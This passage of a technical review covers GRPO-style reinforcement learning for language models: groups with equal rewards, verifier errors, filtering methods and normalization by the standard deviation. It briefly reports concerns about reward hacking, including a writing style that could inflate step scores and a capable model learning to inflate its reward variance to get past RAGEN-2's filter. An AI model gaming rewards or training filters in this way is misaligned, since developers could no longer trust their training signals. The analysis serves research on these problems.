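Disagreement is also a doubtful sign that ratings are unreliable. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of them. The judges differed mainly in strictness. One rubric required an answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the policy's answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer an expected rating of 4.99, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The answer plainly broke the rubric, but the filter set its advantage to zero, so it did not train the policy to avoid such answers.

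Weighting by confidence also doesn't correct a judge that gives nearly everything full marks. An expected rating of 4.99 means almost all the probability is on 5, so the variance is close to zero and the confidence is close to its maximum. The judge therefore keeps nearly its full weight even when it is wrong.

Such a judge's expected ratings may differ only slightly, say 4.99 against 4.97. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn that difference into full-sized advantages whether it reflects quality or an accident of wording. Liu and colleagues' settings list both standardization within groups and reward scaling switched off, so it is unclear whether their runs made that division. They also did not compare a policy trained on one judge's expected ratings with one trained on the same judge's printed ratings, which would be the most direct test of whether the decimals carry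 information. Their closest comparison used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together, with the filter in place. Switching from printed to expected ratings raised the HealthBench score from 0.295 to 0.364. That gain is large, but the switch also introduced weighting by confidence, and moving the filter's threshold from 25% to 30% had changed the same pair's score by almost twice as much.

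## Maths and code verifiers when every answer passes or every answer fails

A verifier for maths or code can correctly give different answers the same score, unlike a language-model judge that scores two answers equally because it missed the difference between them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer key or test suite determines the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A correct verifier fails every answer in a group if the policy can't solve the problem at all, and passes every answer once the policy has mastered it. Neither group gives a training signal, although the verifier's J is still 1.

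### How many groups give no signal

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Of the 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% near the end. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that zero-variance groups made up about 30% to 99% of each batch in two runs. These groups were most common at the start, when the policy failed most problems, and near the end, when it solved most of them.

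Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted only the problems on which every answer failed, before and after one pass through the data.

| Policy | Dataset | Before training | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

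The shares barely fell. After GRPO training, the larger model solved 61.7% of a set of MATH test problems and the smaller one 39.8%, so it is odd that both received no reward on nearly the same share of training problems. Some of these zero rewards may come from the verifier or the answer format rather than the difficulty of the problem.

The average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups will be useful. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. About a quarter of the answers passed. If every problem had that pass rate, around 10% of groups would have had equal rewards, but 65–67% did. The model's pass rate on most problems was far above or below the average, and Xin points out that this would produce a gap even with a perfect verifier.

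*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* applies the idea to whole runs by measuring the proportion of batches with ineffective gradients. This metric strongly predicted stagnation and final performance for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Very hard data would both raise the metric and limit a policy's improvement, so the correlation doesn't establish that ineffective gradients cause stagnation.

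### Training on 190 problems without reward differences

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model only on problems where its sampled answers all pass or all fail. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected 190 such problems from MATH. When they trained the model on these problems with GRPO, the average advantage vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

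The penalty can have "dominated" here without moving the policy far. Its gradient is zero while the policy equals its starting point, so a policy that begins there and gets no reward signal stays there. In ordinary training, other problems will already have moved the policy, and the penalty then pulls it back. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this could make a policy unlearn things on hard problems. The pull was probably weak in the 190-problem experiment, where the penalty's default weight was 0.001.

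Unless the researchers searched only a small part of MATH's 12,500 problems, very few problems had all 512 attempts pass or all 512 fail. In Yu and colleagues' run, however, more than half of the groups of eight had equal rewards. Many groups without a signal therefore probably come from problems that the policy solves occasionally or nearly always, and a larger group would sometimes contain both passes and failures.

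### Replacing or avoiding useless problems

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, replaces the useless groups. Its dynamic sampling draws more problems than a batch needs, generates a full group of answers to each, and scores them. It discards the groups with equal rewards and repeats until the batch is full. Every remaining group has non-zero advantages, but the policy also has to generate the discarded answers. Le and colleagues found that generating answers takes about half the time of a training step.

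GRESO tries to avoid generating groups of answers that all get the same reward. It uses a problem's earlier rewards in training to predict whether the next group will be like this, and if so, skips the problem with some probability. Le and colleagues compared GRESO with dynamic sampling in a small run (Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH) and a large one (Qwen3-8B-Base on a harder set of about 17,000 problems). The scores below are average accuracies over their six maths benchmarks.

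| Method | Answers written, small run | Score | Answers written, large run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 172,032 | 31.1 | 540,672 | 49.9 |
| Dynamic sampling, limited answers | 172,032 | 30.6 | 827,392 | 35.1 |
| Dynamic sampling, as many updates as GRPO | 421,888 | 32.9 | 2,859,008 | 49.6 |
| GRESO, limited answers | 173,600 | 29.6 | 815,232 | 35.9 |
| GRESO, as many updates as GRPO | 272,030 | 32.4 | 2,159,104 | 49.0 |

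At the start of the large run, the policy solved about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch with mixed groups took about 50 times the usual number of answers. The two limited runs made 32 updates each, compared with 1,056 for plain GRPO, and nearly all their answers came from a policy that had hardly begun to learn. Plain GRPO trained on the few mixed groups it got, and presumably its policy improved and more of its groups became useful.

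More surprisingly, filtering didn't help the large run, even with four to five times as many answers as GRPO, and it helped the small run by only one or two points. In these experiments, then, the useless groups wasted a lot of computation but did little to limit the final score. *Prompt replay* (2026) reports a similar result. Its method stores problems that recently gave a strong signal and reuses them alongside new ones. This sharply reduced the number of zero-variance groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy eventually levelled off where the baseline's did. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) keeps the useless problems and adjusts the randomness of the policy's answers according to each problem's history, so that some of the problems give a signal again.

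Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, predict useless problems from their text. Their method, DEPO, trains a small language encoder (BERT) alongside the policy:

1. The encoder reads a problem and predicts what share of the policy's answers will pass. It also predicts the policy's perplexity on the problem, a measure of how unexpected the policy finds the text.
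2. For the first 100 steps, DEPO filters nothing, and the encoder learns from the pass rates that ordinary training produces.
3. From then on, the policy only answers problems with a predicted pass rate between 20% and 80%, and the encoder keeps learning from the results.

Predictions of this kind tend to cluster near the average, which would make the easiest and hardest problems look alike. An additional loss therefore penalizes the encoder when its prediction for a harder problem is not clearly lower than its prediction for an easier one.

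With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO scored 37.9 after 528 GPU hours, DAPO 39.8 after 905, and DEPO 39.4 after 530. DAPO also changes how GRPO clips updates, so dynamic sampling may not account for all of its gain. Combining DEPO's filter with DAPO's other changes gave 40.3 in 530 hours. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, DEPO improved on GRPO by 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the dataset. These differences are small. Without the perplexity prediction, DEPO scored 38.0, hardly better than GRPO, and this result is hard to explain.

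The 20–80% range also discards useful problems. At a pass rate of 10%, more than half of groups of eight answers still contain both passes and failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removes not only zero-variance groups but others too. They chose the range as a rule of thumb because the predictions are noisy.

### RL-ZVP and entropy

Le and colleagues object to throwing these groups away, since a correct answer is worth reinforcing even if the other seven are also correct. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO. In the other groups, each token gets its own advantage, based on its entropy H, which measures how uncertain the policy was when it chose the token:

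- if all answers passed, A = αH
- if all answers failed, A = −α(H_max − H)

α is a constant, and H_max is the highest entropy of any token in the same answer. Suppose an answer contains a token with an entropy of 2, where the policy chose between several ways to continue, and one with an entropy of 0.1, where the next word was nearly certain. If 2 is the maximum, the advantages in an all-pass group are 2α and 0.1α. In an all-fail group they are 0 and −1.9α. RL-ZVP thus reinforces the choices in successful answers most strongly and spares them in failed ones, so that the policy can still explore those paths later.

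RL-ZVP scored 33.9 in the small run and 55.1 in the large one, ahead of every row in the table above, without generating more answers than GRPO. But entropy measures how uncertain the policy was at each point, which doesn't show which step was right. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) tested a replacement for entropy designed to track whether a token is likely to be correct. When both methods trained only on groups without reward differences, the replacement did 3.2% better on average.

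RL-ZVP also needs a reliable verifier, because it trains on the verdict that all the answers share. A judge that gives every answer the same label is harmless under GRPO, but RL-ZVP would turn its labels into updates. If a checker gave every answer a reward of zero, RL-ZVP would treat them all as wrong and suppress them. Le and colleagues tested the method on maths with answer keys.

### VeriGate and step scores

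VeriGate uses a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of an answer's reasoning. A PRM makes more mistakes than an answer key, so Agrawal and colleagues consult it only when every answer in a group has failed. All other groups get their usual GRPO advantages. For each step in an all-fail group, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores for that step and all later steps in the same answer:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

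It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the result as its advantage. Here is an example with two failed answers of three steps each:

| Answer | Step scores | Sums | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.86, 0.36, −0.97 |
| B | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.36, −0.64, −0.97 |

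The policy learns mainly to begin like answer A. This makes sense if A started well and went wrong at the end. But if step scores are never negative, the sums get smaller towards the end of any answer, so final steps tend to fall below the average regardless of quality. Longer answers also tend to have larger sums at the beginning, which could train the policy to add steps.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a trick adds the same amount to every sum in the group or multiplies every sum by the same positive number. They offer this as protection against reward hacking. This result doesn't cover a writing style that raises every *step score* by the same amount, because such a style adds more to early sums than to late ones.

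The reported average gains over GRPO are about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model. These are averages of the relative gain on each benchmark. The average scores rose from 24.8 to 27.8 for the 1.5B model and from 42.0 to 43.6 for the 7B model. About 70% of the 12% comes from AIME, a 30-problem contest, where the 7B model solved three problems instead of the two it solved with GRPO.

Restricting the PRM to all-fail groups has better support. The 1.5B model averaged 10.0 when Agrawal and colleagues used the PRM's combined score as the only reward, and 26.7 when they used the same kind of score only in all-fail groups. Most of the harm came from using the PRM's score in place of a verifier that was working.

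It is less clear whether step scores help a policy solve problems it has never solved. In a test on hard problems, 1.6% of answers passed after training with VeriGate and 1.7% after training on the PRM's combined score alone. A different PRM gave the reasoning a higher score after training with VeriGate, 0.142 against 0.033, so the reasoning may have improved without producing more correct answers.

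### When no attempt ever succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied problems where every answer fails, using a simple puzzle. The input describes a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path. They trained it with Dr. GRPO and with three methods that seemed better suited to zero rewards, and all four finished with a success rate of zero. All four methods worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

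The methods failed for different reasons. VinePPO has the policy continue several times from each intermediate step, and it rewards a step that raises the share of successful continuations. When every continuation fails, that share stays at zero, and so does the reward. *Rewarding Progress* lets another model, called a prover, write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these, 50–60% of the step advantages were non-zero, yet the policy still didn't learn the task and often repeated characters or words until it reached its length limit. They suspect the provers were too different from the policy. Best-of-N-aware finetuning rewards the policy for getting at least one of N attempts right. When failure was nearly certain, it gave failed answers extremely large weights, which also led to repetitive text. A stronger KL penalty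 prevented this, but the policy still didn't learn.

The experiment with provers is a reason for caution about RL-ZVP and VeriGate, which also create non-zero advantages when no answer has passed. Prakash and Buvanesh tested neither method, and their evidence comes from one small model and one type of puzzle. They also had to reimplement several methods because no official code was available.

The model did learn the hard task when half of its training graphs had five branches of five nodes. Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the policy learned to try only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up without searching. In both cases the reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the policy solved only the easy half. The easier problems had to require the same skill as the hard ones. When no suitable easier problems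 exist, the model can train on solutions it didn't produce. ReLIFT, one of the methods compared in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), alternates reinforcement learning with finetuning on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions.

### What early saturation indicates

A policy that passes every problem may have learned to solve problems of that kind or memorized the answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight maths problems to look for signs of which had happened. They defined the saturation step as the first update at which the average reward reached 99% of its maximum for that run. The gains below are in percentage points, from the start of training to that step. SCP-Hard is a set of science questions.

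| Policy | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

After saturation, none of the three gained more than 3.3 points on these tests. The Llama model reached full marks on its training problems fastest and improved least elsewhere. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the result. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check whether the reasoning in correct answers supported the conclusion. Llama's reasoning supported it much less often, and they conclude that the Llama model was memorizing.

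The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model was already instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not. The Qwen models may have gained partly by learning how to present an answer. And on MATH-500, the Qwen model that saturated earlier gained slightly more. Another experiment, with one Llama base model, is more convincing. After finetuning on worked-out reasoning, the model saturated later and improved more on new problems. Finetuning on final solutions to the same problems mostly didn't have this effect. The finetuning changed the model's reasoning as well as how quickly it saturated, so early saturation is better understood as a symptom of memorization than a cause of poor generalization.

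### Why late failures are often verifier errors

So far the verifier has been correct. Even a small error rate matters more as the policy improves, because genuine mistakes become rare while the supply of correct answers to misjudge grows. Suppose 99% of the policy's answers are correct, and the verifier catches every wrong answer but also fails 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it fails the 10 wrong ones and 19.8 of the 990 correct ones. About two thirds of its failing verdicts (19.8 out of 29.8) are then mistakes. The same verifier produces very different shares at other levels of accuracy:

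| Correct answers | Failing verdicts that are mistakes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 98% | 49% |
| 99% | 66% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

J is 0.98 in every row, so it gives no warning. If the errors are independent, 21.5% of groups of eight contain at least one failure, and in 64% of those mixed groups no answer is wrong. A mixed group usually has only one failing answer, which gets an advantage of −2.65. Dynamic sampling keeps every group with unequal rewards, so it would fill the entire batch with mixed groups. DEPO's filter would tend to remove them, since their predicted pass rate is far above 80%.

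Random verifier errors are less harmful than they sound, because a wrong answer is still much more likely to fail than a correct one. In GRPO runs reported in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), deliberately failing 10% of correct answers at random lowered the average score from 48.4 to 47.8, and passing 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8. Neither experiment shows what happens when the policy is 99% accurate and few of its answers are actually wrong. Systematic errors are a bigger concern. If the verifier always rejects a certain notation, the policy learns to avoid it, and late in training this may be most of what it learns.

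The effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the policy ever gives that wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call a wrong label inactive if the policy has zero probability of producing it, and active otherwise (*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, 2026). An inactive label fails every answer, so the group provides no training signal, while an active label rewards a mistake. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice the effect depends on whether the wrong answer appears among the rollouts.

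One MATH-style problem in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* is to find what a man spends on pills over 14 days. The correct total is $574, but the answer key lists the daily cost, $41. If seven answers are $574 and one is $41, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. If all eight are $574, they all fail and every advantage is zero. An incorrect key can therefore stop affecting training once the policy no longer makes the matching mistake.

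Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with various shares of wrong labels. The inactive labels were text the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers it had just produced. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, where the untrained model averaged 24.8.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
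| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. But between 30% and 70%, the differences were at most 1.8 points. The active labels were a harsh test because they followed the policy's current mistakes, while errors in a real answer key stay the same.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured something close to the share in the 99% example. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of about 250,000 maths problems, then re-examined 226,000 answers that a common rule-based verifier had failed. Two language models judged 38.5% of these to be correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. The verifier had rejected roughly a tenth of the correct answers among the million or so written, but these made up more than a third of its failing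 verdicts.

Many such errors occur outside mixed groups. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the verifier found no correct answer to 50% of the problems, while the language models found none to only 35%. On the 15% where they differed, the verifier's errors had removed a possible signal instead of creating a misleading one. Xin's data also suggest that errors cluster. Within a group of eight answers, the errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the group gave about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent answers. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin cautions that some of the correlation may reflect problem difficulty.

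The more the errors cluster, the fewer of them fall in mixed groups, so the share there could be well below two thirds. There is no known direct measurement of this share, or of how it changes as a policy approaches 99% accuracy. Measuring it would require re-examining the failed answers in mixed groups at several points in a run.

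## Agents trained on nearly equal rewards

GRPO does not update the policy when all the rewards in a group are equal, but it does when they differ slightly. How useful that update is depends on whether the small differences are meaningful. *RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, studies this problem in agents, which are language models that act over several turns and write out their reasoning before each action. It finds that an agent trained on nearly equal rewards can end up with reasoning that looks varied but has little to do with its current situation.

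### Template collapse

The paper's name for this failure is template collapse. Developers often monitor an agent's reasoning by its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is for a given input. Entropy can stay high during template collapse, as a standard identity from information theory shows:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs. H(Z | X), which entropy monitors track, is the variety that remains when the input is fixed. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

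Suppose two agents each face four puzzles equally often. The first has a separate plan for each puzzle and always uses it. The second picks one of four stock plans at random, whatever the puzzle. Both use their four plans equally often, so H(Z) is 2 bits for each. For the first agent, the mutual information between puzzle and plan is 2 bits and H(Z | X) is zero. For the second, the mutual information is zero and H(Z | X) is 2 bits. A developer who tracked only H(Z | X) as a measure of diversity would prefer the second agent.

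Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it from the training batch. They compute the probability the policy assigns to a piece of reasoning under the prompt that produced it and under every other prompt in the batch. If the text is no more probable under its own prompt than under the others, it is a template. A simpler version measures how often the text is most probable under its own prompt. With 64 prompts, complete collapse would reduce this to 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

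In the unfiltered training run, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign, but the correlation is modest and some runs don't fit it, as an agent can describe its own puzzle accurately and still plan badly. In one set of experiments on a box-pushing puzzle, the run with the highest mutual information score (0.91) solved only 16% of the puzzles, the fewest of all, while the run that solved the most (45%) scored 0.36.

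Formatting and reasoning length were easier to check but less useful for detecting template collapse. Some runs kept nearly perfect formatting while mutual information was low. Reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs that the researchers examined for this, and they regard this shortening as a symptom of collapse. But one of the eight runs used their own remedy for collapse, so shorter reasoning is not specific to collapse.

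### Does regularization outweigh the task?

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse by splitting each update into a task gradient, which comes from the rewards, and a regularization gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus for unpredictable text. Low reward variance limits the task gradient, as in the theory of flat objectives for reward models, but does not affect the regularization gradient.

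Suppose that on a typical prompt the task gradient has size 4 and the regularization gradient has size 1, so regularization makes up 20% of the combined size. On a prompt with a hundredth of the reward variance, the limit on the task gradient is ten times lower. A task gradient of 0.4 would raise regularization's share to 71%. According to the paper, regularization acts the same way on every prompt, so when it dominates, it erases the differences between the agent's responses to different prompts.

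The researchers tested this by sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the regularization gradient stayed flat. This confirms that the balance shifts, but other results in the paper make it doubtful that regularization causes the collapse. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose reasoning did depend on the input, and an appendix proves that a policy close enough to the starting model must have similar mutual information. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause, because it rewards variety even when the variety is unrelated to the prompt. However, a second appendix reports that mutual information fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline and stayed stable in runs that used entropy or KL regularization as a remedy. If regularization were making the reasoning less dependent on the input, mutual information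 should have fallen most in those runs.

Noise in the task gradient is another possible cause. *RAGEN-2* is inconsistent about the task gradients it measured for the prompts with the least reward variance, describing them once as nearly vanishing and once as substantial but with almost no useful signal. The second description is plausible for PPO, which most of the runs used. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group average, so a group with equal rewards can still produce an update if that prediction is off.

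### The variance filter

*RAGEN-2* proposes training only on prompts with enough reward variance. After the policy has made several attempts at each prompt, the software ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for at least 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 16 and the target is 14.4. The first three add up to 15, so the other five are dropped. The dropped prompts contribute neither a task gradient nor a regularization gradient.

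The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with eight prompts per step and 16 attempts at each, and covered four tasks:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. It earns 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per move.
- **FrozenLake** asks the agent to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The ice occasionally sends it in the wrong direction. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.
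- **MetaMathQA** consists of maths questions that the agent may retry, with the reward halved each time.
- **Countdown** asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. A correct one earns 1, and one that uses the right numbers but misses the target earns 0.1.

In Sokoban, for example, rewards are nearly equal when every attempt fails without moving a box onto a target. The rewards then differ only by the penalty for each move and a penalty of 0.1 for badly formatted answers. An agent trained on these attempts would learn to make fewer moves, which does not help it solve the puzzle.

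The table gives the highest success rate during training, in per cent, without and then with the filter.

| Training method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

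The filter raised the success rate in 30 of 40 comparisons, including runs with other models. It also shortened training steps by 26–41% in the Sokoban runs, because the update used fewer attempts. The size of the gain is uncertain, because different tables in the paper give gains of 16.0, 10.7 and 8.0 points for PPO on Sokoban with the same model and the same number of prompts and attempts. Most of the gains on the maths tasks are smaller than the differences between these figures.

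The researchers also divided the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each. The two quarters with the most variance produced success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the two with the least produced 10.7% and 11.0%. Mutual information fell in the same order, from 0.95 to 0.73. So agents learn more from high-variance prompts, but they would even without regularization, because a group with equal rewards gives the agent nothing to learn about the task. It is harder to explain why an agent trained only on the half of the prompts with the least variance reached 29%, compared with 17% for an agent trained on all of them. Either low-variance prompts are less harmful than the theory implies, or success rates on Sokoban vary a great deal from run to run.

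The filter also depends on variance reflecting real differences between attempts. To test this, the researchers made the ice in FrozenLake more slippery, so luck decided more of the outcomes. The filter helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80–100%. Luck spreads out the rewards just as skill does, and the filter can't distinguish the two. The researchers also warn that a capable model could learn to inflate its reward variance to get past the filter.

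As a simple check before using the filter, they suggest dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped. It was 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where the filter lowered performance by 5 points, which means the prompts had similar variances and the filter was discarding useful data. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

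### How dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise

GRPO has a built-in response to low variance, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, illustrate the effect with two groups of three answers:

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.408 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
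| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.0408 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

The gaps in the second group are a tenth as large, but the advantages are identical. If a judge's score for the same answer typically varies by 0.05 between readings, the order of the first group is almost certainly right, but the order of the second could easily be due to chance.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, which introduces a training method called DARLING, describes this with a simple model. Each reward is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, so the variance of the rewards is approximately the variance in quality plus the variance of the error, τ². If τ is 0.05, error makes up about 1.5% of the reward variance in a group of answers with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and 60% in a group with true qualities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation of each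 group's rewards scales both groups to a variance of 1, so the same error of 0.05 becomes 0.12 in the first group's advantages and 0.77 in the second's.

*RAGEN-2* expresses the same problem as a lower bound on the error in the estimated gradient ĝ for a prompt:

E‖ĝ − g‖² ≥ (1/K) · (τ² / V) · E‖s‖²

Here g is the gradient that infinitely many attempts would give, K is the number of attempts, V is the total reward variance, and s is the direction in parameter space that makes an attempt more likely. Without the division, the bound is the same but without V. In the example, τ²/V is 0.015 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so if both groups have the same K and E‖s‖², the minimum error is about 40 times as large for the second.

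In this analysis, division multiplies the useful part of each prompt's gradient and the error by the same factor. The ratio between them stays the same, so the bound does not mean that division makes each prompt's gradient less reliable. The harm comes when the optimizer combines prompts in a batch. The second group's small differences would otherwise have little influence beside the first group's large ones, but division gives a group that is mostly error as much influence as one that is mostly signal.

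### Evidence for dropping the division

The DARLING paper tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with a reward model as the judge. GPT-4o compared the trained policy's answers with those of a reference model. Removing the division raised GRPO's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. DARLING, which also rewards answers for differing from one another, rose from 51.6% to 55.2% on AlpacaEval but fell from 69.7% to 68.8% on creative writing. The variety of its answers improved most, from 3.4 distinct answers per prompt to 5.5. The division made little difference on maths problems with 0/1 rewards, which have little error to magnify.

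Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that leaving out the division by the standard deviation helped even with maths rewards, provided that the problems were easy. They trained Qwen3 base models on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems. On the easy ones, the policy soon answered nearly everything correctly, so the standard deviation became very small, and leaving out the division made training more stable and more effective. On the hard ones, the rewards stayed more varied and the division hardly mattered. However, the standard deviation they removed was calculated over the whole batch of prompts, whereas GRPO calculates one for each group, so the result bears only indirectly on GRPO.

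In their next experiment, they subtracted the group's average reward in every run, then divided by either the group's standard deviation or the batch's. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better. It keeps the overall size of the updates steady but divides every group by the same number, so a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 has a tenth of the influence of one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

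Weng and colleagues instead multiply each answer's distance from the group's average reward by a fixed factor of 6. Their reward combines rubric scores, an overall rating and automatic checks of requirements such as length. With this method, the advantages in the table above become −3, 0 and 3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. In one comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy, this version improved faster than standard normalization and reached a higher peak, both on the training reward and on a test of instruction following. The comparison was a single run with a weaker judge than in their main experiments, and they describe it as a diagnostic. The factor of 6 also changes the size of the updates, which could account for some of the difference.

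### Evidence for keeping it

Small differences in reward can also be real, and a policy may then need the division to learn from them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The policy wrote four answers per question, and each answer's reward was the sum of two scores, one from −3 to 3 for making the right calls and one of 1 or 0 for whether it used the required format. The table gives averages over five runs.

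| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division barely affected accuracy, but the share of answers in the correct format averaged 0%, which means it was 0% in every run. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the scale of the rewards suggests a more specific explanation. At the start, fewer than one answer in twenty had the right format, so only about 18% of groups of four would contain one if the answers were independent. Without the division, a single well-formatted answer in a group of four otherwise equal answers would get an advantage of 0.75, while the answers in a group split evenly between the best and worst tool calls would get 3 and −3. With the division, the well-formatted answer gets 1.73 and the answers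 in the evenly split group get 1 and −1. Without it, the format could therefore have too little influence to be learned, or the policy could lose it as a side effect of learning something else.

Software assigned both rewards by fixed rules, so the division had little noise to magnify. The result therefore doesn't contradict the DARLING experiments. It shows that leaving out the division gives more influence to whichever reward has the wider range, whether or not the developer intended that. The researchers tested this variant on only one model.

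In *RAGEN-2*'s results without the filter, GRPO reached 70.9% on FrozenLake, while Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, reached 23.2%. On the other three tasks, they were within a point of each other. The division may not be the reason for the FrozenLake gap, because Dr. GRPO also averages differently over the tokens of an answer and the paper doesn't investigate the gap.

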